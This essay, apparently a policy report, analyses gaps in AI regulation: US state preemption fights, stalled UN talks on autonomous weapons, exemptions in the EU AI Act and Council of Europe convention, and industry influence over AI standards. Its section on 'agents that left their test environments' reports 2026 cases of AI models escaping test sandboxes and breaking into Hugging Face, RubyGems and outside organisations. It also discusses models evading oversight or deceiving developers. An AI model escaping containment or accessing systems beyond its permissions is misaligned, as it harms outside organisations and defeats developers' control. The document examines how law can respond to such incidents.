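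The main concessions in this retreat came out of a dispute within Colorado between companies, consumer groups and a sceptical governor. The Trump administration does not seem to have been the main cause, since the first postponement came four months before the executive order. Polis had doubts from the beginning, and wrote when he signed the law that he would prefer a national approach. In March 2026, before xAI sued, a working group he had convened proposed a replacement similar to the one the legislature later adopted. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators or discouraged them from restoring the stricter duties. They acted before any court had ruled on the law's validity, so the case did not settle what other states may require.

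### A federal draft with duties of its own

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would replace some state AI rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page bill as focused on the safety of AI models and their effects on the workforce. The bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would leave in place laws on how people use or deploy AI.

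Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

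The draft might leave internal deployment more regulated than the state laws do. Trahan's office said the draft would create federal standards for auditing, which legislators in California and New York had removed from their own bills. A fine that grows daily could also exceed New York's new $3 million maximum within a week. The value of an auditing standard would depend on who chooses the auditors and what they may inspect.

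Other state rules would disappear. Roll Call quotes a document from Trahan's office that describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and lists other Californian laws as preempted, including one that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft does not distinguish between the two terms, but for anyone who wants to know what went into a model, the difference is whether a federal duty replaces the Californian one.

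Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the current floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its coverage of catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Steinhauser's test is useful because it requires comparing protection with preemption on each subject, and the draft seems to pass it for safety frameworks but fail it for training data.

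The line between development and use would also cause disputes. If a state required chatbots for children to refuse sexual conversations, a developer could argue that compliance meant retraining the model, so the law regulated development. The state would reply that the law regulated a service. Until courts decided, cautious legislators might avoid the subject.

The three-year limit is less reassuring than it appears, because Congress can extend it. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Congress chose to continue the ban each time by holding another vote, but states had less and less reason to plan for its end.

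The table puts the proposals in order of how much regulation they would leave, from least to most.

| Proposal | State rules displaced | Federal duties added | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific rules, for ten years | None | Criminal law and general law, such as law on discrimination |
| Cruz and Blackburn's version, June 2025 | Many of the same rules, for five years, in states that took new broadband money | None | General law, some state rules on matters such as child safety, and all rules in states that refused the money |
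| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Rules on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks for the largest developers, with daily fines | State rules on use and deployment, and the federal duties |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None directly | All state rules, unless a court strikes them down or a state gives way |

The order comes last only because it has little legal force of its own. If enough states yielded to it, it could leave less regulation in place than the June draft would.

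### The case for one national standard

A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot follow one set of training rules for California and another for Texas. It will usually follow the strictest rules, so legislators whom Texans did not elect decide how a developer makes a product that Texans use. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states partly to prevent this. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Even where the resulting laws do not conflict, companies must track different definitions, deadlines and forms, and large developers can afford the lawyers more easily than smaller ones.

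Unlike states, the federal government also has classified information about foreign threats and staff who test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. A state attorney general who suspects that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may have nobody to ask. A national law would also protect people in states that have passed no AI laws, which a California law cannot guarantee.

These are good reasons to prefer federal rules on how developers build advanced models, but they are less convincing for rules on how people use AI. An employer in Denver can follow Colorado's rules on hiring software without changing how it hires in Dallas, just as it follows Colorado's other employment laws. States can also try different rules and learn which work, which is useful when nobody is sure how to regulate the technology. The June draft follows this distinction, so it would leave in place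 most of the patchwork of state rules that companies complain about.

Most of the argument also depends on Congress adopting a standard. Federal officials' expertise protects nobody if they have no rule to enforce, and people in states without AI laws gain nothing when California loses its own. Only the points about compliance costs and one state's influence over another support a moratorium on state laws by itself. Defenders of a moratorium can answer that it would give Congress time to write a careful law, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for companies to accept such a law. The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that carmakers had come to support federal emission limits in the 1960s because states were starting to write their own. AI developers who no longer faced state laws would have less to gain from a federal one.

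The November 2026 elections made a moratorium on state AI rules without federal duties less likely, since Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any such standard would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can therefore block a strict federal law, and Democrats can block one that only removes state rules. If neither side compromises, existing law will continue to regulate developers in California, and states that have not acted will remain silent.

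### Consensus in the weapons talks

Deadlock has a more uniform effect in the international talks on autonomous weapons, because there are few existing rules to preserve. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person's intervention, and governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention contains general provisions, and states ban or restrict particular weapons through separate protocols. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists five. One, from 1995, banned lasers designed to blind people before anyone had used them, so the convention's members have shown that they can regulate a weapon in advance.

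The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, which means that they adopt a text without a vote once nobody objects. Consensus becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each member had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. At 95% each, the chance would be roughly one in 700. A simple majority would be practically certain in either case. Governments don't decide independently, since they follow their allies, but the arithmetic shows why a text with overwhelming support can still fail.

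In *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), an IFSH policy brief, the political scientist Elvira Rosert says she thinks opponents of arms control have repeatedly used consensus to protect their military interests. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly blamed deadlock partly on the exploitation of consensus in its yearbook. Rosert acknowledges that consensus also has advantages, because governments are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted and because it encourages them to persuade one another.

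The present silence is only partial, because the laws of war apply to every weapon. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians. But no binding rule sets how much control a person must keep over a weapon that chooses its own targets. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, so it does not supply one.

Some governments believe that existing law is enough. A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records Turkey's view that references to human control should not create new legal standards and that the talks should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey also wanted the talks to stay within the convention and continue by consensus. A government can sincerely hold all these views, but requiring consensus would suit any opponent of a treaty, whatever its reasons, because it gives that opponent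 a veto.

Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, show how many governments want action. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, this resolution urged the convention's members to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

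None of these resolutions committed anyone to a treaty, so the votes overstate the support for one. The United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea all voted for the 2023 resolution and later resisted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives a more relevant figure: 130 countries have endorsed a binding instrument. The convention has fewer than 130 members, so some of these countries must be outside it. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign may count generously, but supporters are still a majority unless its figures are far too high.

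### What the 2026 conference decided

A group of government experts had spent three years preparing for the conference. Its mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The members could therefore work on definitions and safeguards without settling whether the result would be binding. They agreed on their final report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Consensus is easier to reach when the most disputed question is postponed, in this case until November.

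Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed to start negotiating binding rules. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia prevented the conference from adopting its agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. Drawing on press reports, Stanciuc recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally to get around the veto.

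In the formal sessions, Russia could hold up a weapons treaty by disputing who could attend. Governments argued about the substance elsewhere. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Early on 21 November, the conference decided that members will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the laws of war and that the expert group will report back in 2028. Stanciuc notes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, adds that members must elaborate the instrument by consensus.

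The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, but governments are now to work on the instrument itself. UN bodies have also used "elaborate" in mandates to draft treaties, including the one that led to the 2024 convention on cybercrime. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, but consensus still applies, so any member can reject a binding text in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

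Russia's obstruction was the most visible cause of the result, but probably not the only sufficient one. If Russia had withdrawn its objections, the United States and several of its allies could still have refused a binding mandate. Russia's power was therefore operative in Lukes's sense. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters also chose to soften their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

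### Can the majority go ahead?

The convention offers a way around a blocked conference. Under Article 8, any member may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN has to convene a conference to negotiate it. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 members. By then, 66 had accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. That was enough for a majority, though they might not all vote to call a conference that Russia and the United States opposed.

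The treaty's English text, as printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), requires members to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. If that precedent is binding, a majority can start negotiations on a protocol, but one state can still block its adoption.

Rosert argues that the custom of deciding by consensus is not binding. Delegates in 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and in 1995 the UN's legal office advised that this failure to decide had not created a rule for the future. Members were free to choose another procedure. Rosert recommends that they keep trying for consensus but allow a two-thirds majority to decide if they fail. However, the members have reinforced the custom by following it. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) contains a formal statement that members had always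 proceeded by consensus and never taken a decision by vote.

If Rosert is right, the veto survives partly because most members tolerate it. They have a reason to, since a vote to change the procedure might drive out the countries whose weapons matter most. But a majority that could change the procedure shares some responsibility for what it prevents.

Supporters can also negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after failing to get bans under the convention. At the convention's 2008 meeting, a Canadian delegate complained that most members wanted to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions but the group's mandate did not reflect this (United Nations, 2008). Supporters can also turn to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and its supporters took the same text to the Assembly,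 which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

### A treaty without the main military powers

The most serious objection to going ahead is that such a treaty would bind few of the leading developers of autonomous weapons, which include Russia, the United States, Israel and China. If they stayed out, the treaty would mostly restrain governments that were unlikely to build such weapons anyway, and might put any member with a well-armed neighbour at a disadvantage. Autonomy is also becoming more useful in battle, because a drone that needs no pilot can keep operating when its communications are jammed.

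The history of the landmine treaty gives this objection considerable support. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Russia laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine after 2022, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because of the Russian threat.

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, member states destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines almost ended. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly restrict exports and deter companies in member states from supplying parts. It might also attract more militarily important states than critics expect. According to Stop Killer Robots, the states ready to negotiate include some that have declared a military interest in these weapons.

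Keeping opponents in the same talks might achieve more. Rosert cites research suggesting that governments gradually adjust their positions when they keep hearing the arguments for a norm, an effect that a separate process would weaken. But after more than a decade of talks, the United States moved the other way, voting for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025. A change of president explains that better than anything said in Geneva, but it also means that an election can undo patient persuasion.

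The objection gives supporters a sound reason to keep bargaining with Russia and the United States, but it does not give those two governments a reason to stop other states from binding themselves, which under the landmine precedent they could not do anyway. Russia's veto is enough to explain why the protocol is missing from the convention. There is no treaty at all partly because most supporters judge that one without the main military powers is not yet worth having.

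## Exemptions written into AI laws

A legislature can adopt a binding AI law and still leave much of the subject unregulated. The EU AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, including rules on policing, hiring and advanced models, but its scope, definitions and thresholds determine which police forces, employers and models those rules cover.

Because thresholds differ, a developer can have duties in one jurisdiction and none in another. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has the EU's extra safety duties and none of California's. Such thresholds spare small developers, and officials can apply them before anyone knows what a model can do. But they measure the scale of training, so a more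 efficient method can produce an equally dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Definitions also give companies a reason to rearrange or relabel what they do. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that may comply with the AI Act's wording but defeats its purpose.

The Act's successive drafts help show who wanted each exemption. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators for the three institutions agreed on the main terms in private in December 2023.

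| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and security | Excludes exclusively military systems | Excludes military, defence and national security uses | Same as the Commission | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Research | No exemption | Exempts scientific systems and all research on AI systems | Exempts research and testing before release, except real-world testing | Exempts scientific systems, and research and testing before release, except real-world testing |
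| Listed high-risk uses | Always high-risk | Not high-risk if the output is "purely accessory" to a decision | High-risk only if the risk is significant; an authority can object | Provider may decide that the risk is not significant |
| Register of police and migration systems | Public, without instructions for use | No registration | Public, and also covers public bodies that use a system | Closed to the public |

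### Military and national security uses

The European Commission proposed excluding military systems from the AI Act, and national governments extended the exclusion to defence and national security. In January 2025, the journalism group Investigate Europe reported from records of closed meetings that France had led the campaign for broad security exemptions. The final text restores the Commission's word "exclusively", so the Act still covers a surveillance system that an intelligence agency shares with the police.

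The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons. The first reason partly reflects a limit on the EU's powers, and the EU can't be blamed for not regulating what it has no authority over. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice reviewed a British law that made telecoms companies hand data to the security agencies, and held that EU law applied to the companies' duties even though the purpose was national security. The EU could therefore probably have regulated the companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies, yet the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The treaties explain the exclusion of the agencies better than the exclusion of their suppliers.

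Armies must still obey the laws of war, and intelligence services must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights and national rules on surveillance. These laws can make a particular use of AI unlawful, but they don't generally require a supplier to test a system for errors or document how it works, as the AI Act does for civilian systems.

The exclusion also does not exempt a general-purpose model from the Act just because an army buys it. In Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, accepts that military uses are outside the Act but points to the Commission's powers to obtain information and evaluate models. The Office could therefore examine the model a defence company builds on, but not how the army uses it.

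### Research and testing

The Commission's draft of the EU AI Act had no research exemption. The Council and Parliament each added one, and the final Act includes both. The preamble says they protect scientific freedom and innovation. Pistillo explains that Article 2(6), which exempts purely scientific systems, can cover a system already in use, while Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing, stops applying once a developer releases a system or puts it into service.

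The Act does not define scientific research, but its preamble contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo interprets the boundary using a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it would be exempt, but a model that improves a company's training methods would not.

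Pistillo doubts that this analogy can settle every case. Scale is a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific. Purpose is often mixed, because a general discovery about learning may become the basis of the next commercial model. Research that qualifies for either exemption must still comply with data protection and other EU law.

### The high-risk filter

The EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and applies its main duties to systems built for those uses. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect deviations from past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory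 work for an assessment. A program that sorts job applications by the post applied for might qualify, but a program that profiles applicants by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics never does.

Business groups had argued that the Commission's list would burden trivial software, and both the Council and Parliament agreed that it needed a filter. They disagreed about who should apply it. Parliament wanted providers to notify an authority, which would have three months to object. In the final Act, providers record their reasoning, enter the system in a register and go ahead. More than 100 civil society groups asked negotiators to remove the filter, and Parliament's lawyers criticised the emerging compromise in October 2023.

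The filter is reasonable in principle, since a simple tool such as a spelling checker is not dangerous just because a court uses it. Its weakness is that the provider, which would have to pay for compliance, is the first to judge whether the system is exempt. Authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning, reclassify the system and impose a fine, but they need a reason to investigate. It is too early to know how often providers will misuse the filter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators amended the Act in 2026 and it will take full effect only in 2028, partly because they postponed the high-risk duties.

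General law may still apply to a system that the filter exempts. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that calls its score merely preparatory could therefore still have duties to the person it scores.

### Policing, migration and borders

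The AI Act treats many police and migration systems as high-risk, but relaxes the rules for them. It also bans live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The Commission proposed exceptions and the governments defended them, while Parliament voted for a complete ban. The compromise requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use, usually in advance. Parliament also wanted to ban software intended to detect emotions at borders, in policing, at work and in schools, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools.

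These were public disputes over a familiar technology. The register received less attention, although it affects whether anyone can complain, because a traveller whom software wrongly marks as suspicious may never learn that the software exists. Governments argued that publicity would help criminals evade detection. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, which the Commission's draft already did, but a weaker reason to conceal that a system is in use.

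Parliament and the Council did tighten one provision. The Commission had proposed exempting AI components already in the EU's large border and police databases from the Act unless they changed significantly. The final version requires those components to comply by the end of 2030.

Police forces and border agencies must also follow data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use self-learning systems to assess air passengers under the EU's passenger data law. The court based this ruling on a law that did not mention AI, two years before the AI Act was adopted.

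### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For other private firms, each state may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures".

An early draft of the treaty covered public and private bodies alike. According to press accounts, the United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to focus on the public sector, while the European Commission wanted it to include companies. US participation was valuable because most of the leading developers are American, and the United States signed in September 2024. The tradeoff was that a state can join without imposing any new binding rule on those developers. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places duties directly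 on companies, including foreign ones.

The two texts are closer on security. States need not apply the convention to national security activities, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

The convention is clearer than the AI Act about tests that go wrong. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". If a system in development steals people's private data, the exemption can end without anyone having to decide whether the developer has released the system.

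### Internal deployment under two laws

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment: uncertain scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and authorities' lack of information. METR, an evaluation group that Pistillo cites, estimated that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. The gaps therefore affect some of the most capable models.

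The uncertainty over scope in the EU comes from a distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained program, and a system combines it with the tools and permissions it needs to do a job. The rules on systems can apply when a company puts one into service for its "own use in the Union", but the rules on general-purpose models apply only once a model is on the market. Pistillo connects the two sets of rules by arguing that a developer must build a model into a system before the model can do useful work. Using that system internally puts it into service, and under Recital 97 of the preamble, the model then counts as placed on the market.

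However, the same recital says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to plan a company's office moves would fit that description. One that writes much of the code for the next commercial model probably would not, because the company's product depends on it. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as one way of placing a model on the market.

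Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be perverse, since the Act could then cover a company's narrow internal tools but not its most powerful ones. This is a strong argument about the Act's purpose, though a court might answer that legislators chose lighter rules for models. The EU may also lack jurisdiction if a developer runs a model only in San Francisco and nobody uses its output in Europe.

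SB 53 avoids most of this by explicitly mentioning internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But they have to publish the required report on a new model only when they release it to others. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer covered by SB 53 might not have to report that its model broke into another company's servers if nobody was hurt.

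Neither law fully solves the problem of changing systems. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must update their assessments when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for a model's safety has been "materially undermined". In California, developers set their own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures between quarterly summaries. If an internal system improves by 1% on each of 60 working days, no single change looks important, but the system ends up about 82% better. Kwon and Casper suggest tying new assessments to what a system can do or what access it has, so that giving it permission to start training runs, for example, would trigger one.

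The third gap makes the other two harder to detect. The EU's code requires detailed reports on models that developers place on the market. For a model used only internally, the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. It can ask for more, but it has to know there is something to ask about. California's authorities face a similar problem.

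### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. A question about the Act's scope that had mostly interested specialists now involved harm to outside organisations.

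Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Two days later the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, and in October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had volunteered documents that the Office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

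The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts testing before release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, so it would not include an accidental escape. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. Article 2(8) would be little help, however, if a company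 had already released the model it was testing.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including such testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. It also told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of main training until retirement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. A developer can hardly manage that risk if the duty begins only after a model is released.

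That is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but the exemption's wording still favours the companies if they used an unreleased model only for tests. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. If the exemption turned out to be that broad, he said, legislators would have to update the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, replied in effect that no update was needed, because the Act could not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent.

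The Commission has treated one escape as covered by the Act. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report after models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. No court has ruled on this interpretation, so it is too early to say that the Act is silent about escaped models.

Even if the Commission won the argument over scope, it would not have every remedy it needs. Sioli and Soares both say the AI Office can restrict models on the European market, and the Act supports them, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that it cannot. That power would not help with internal models, because they are not on the market. For those, the Office would have to rely on fines of up to 3% of a company's annual turnover and on demands for safeguards, such as cutting off a model's internet access during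 tests.

Other laws only partly make up for these exemptions. European hacking laws generally require a person to have gained access intentionally, which is hard to prove when a model acted on its own. Gori noted that under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want this to happen, or whether it must also have taken proper precautions.

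### How the exemptions arose

Politicians openly fought over the exceptions for facial recognition, the high-risk filter and the convention's treatment of private firms. Campaigners objected to the proposals, and the results are compromises or defeats. They may show that governments and companies had more influence than the people affected, but not that anyone kept the questions from being decided. The convention is the least open of these cases. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had got civil society groups excluded from the meetings where states drafted the text.

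The national security exclusion, the closed register and the research exemptions received much less public debate. Some groups did campaign against the first two, but governments worked out their position in closed meetings, and Parliament gave way while bargaining over many other subjects. Finding out what Parliament received in return would require the negotiators' notes. The research exemptions probably attracted little attention simply because both institutions wanted to protect science and hardly anyone opposed that.

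The uncertainty about internal models seems to come mainly from drafting. The Commission wrote its proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT, for systems that companies sell or use for a known purpose. According to the European Parliament's timeline, legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. They attached it to a law whose duties already depended on market release, and no known draft exempted internal deployment. In McConnell and ’t Hart's terms this looks like inadvertent inaction, though the text would be the same if someone had privately asked for the omission.

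That explanation will be harder to accept if the gap remains after the next revision. Legislators had largely settled the 2026 amendments before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so they can't be blamed for not responding to it. They now know that an unreleased model can break into another company's systems. If they reopen the Act and leave Article 2(8) unchanged, they will have to explain why, and researchers will be able to check who asked them to leave it alone.

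## Standards left to private bodies, and rules that wait for them

Even where no exemption applies, an AI Act duty may have little practical content at first. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 9 requires that any remaining risk be "acceptable". The Act gives no figures for these, so a company that builds hiring software still has to find out how accurate the software must be.

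Suppose the software assesses 900 applicants from a majority group with 97% accuracy and 100 from a minority group with 77% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so it would pass a test that requires 90% overall but fail one that requires 90% for each group. Choosing between these tests means deciding who should bear the software's mistakes. Legislators left such choices largely to technical standards, which in EU law had previously dealt with product safety, such as whether a toy could catch fire. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2023 that the organisations writing the standards seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide questions of fundamental rights.

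### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements, and the European Commission has asked standards organisations to supply the details. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

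The national organisations appoint experts to the committee, and its working groups write the drafts. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country can comment then, even without belonging to a national organisation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national organisations then normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the law and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

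A harmonised standard has legal effect once the Commission cites it. Authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* points out that few firms can ignore this advantage.

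The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard but does not write it. In January 2025 it told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of standards (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail, as the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and national governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

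### Who sits on the committee

Experts usually join through a national organisation, which may charge a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an unnamed expert who saw people from seven countries express much the same view, then realised they all had the same manager. The work also takes years, which is easier for a large company that can pay someone to attend throughout than for a small charity that has to take staff away from other work.

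The EU covers part of the cost for four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The average annual grants range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, but they pay for work on all kinds of standards. The Commission says EU money offsets most of these organisations' costs, but acknowledges that they still struggle with how long and expensive the process is. Some of them have influential positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a group that tries to make the committee more inclusive.

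No official figures show who employs the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, searched online profiles and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations.

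The Commission cites a different count in its reply to the Ombudsman. In a questionnaire that the inclusiveness group sent in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission was defending itself against Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, so each side had a reason to prefer its own figure. Both methods could also mislead, because consultants advertise their work online more than civil servants do, and people who care about diversity are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. "Independent" experts may also have corporate clients.

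An industry majority seems more likely, because the Commission told the campaign group in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added, correctly, that technical standards need industry's knowledge. But a headcount doesn't show who wrote the important passages, and outsiders have little chance of finding out, because the committee's code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or employer, and its agendas and minutes are not public.

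In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission had already resisted applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude AI companies. That is a reasonable argument for letting companies take part, but it does not justify concealing which ones do.

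### Why the standards are late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. They published the final text in July 2024, which left the committee less than ten months to finish standards that matched it. The Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, but the committee missed that date too.

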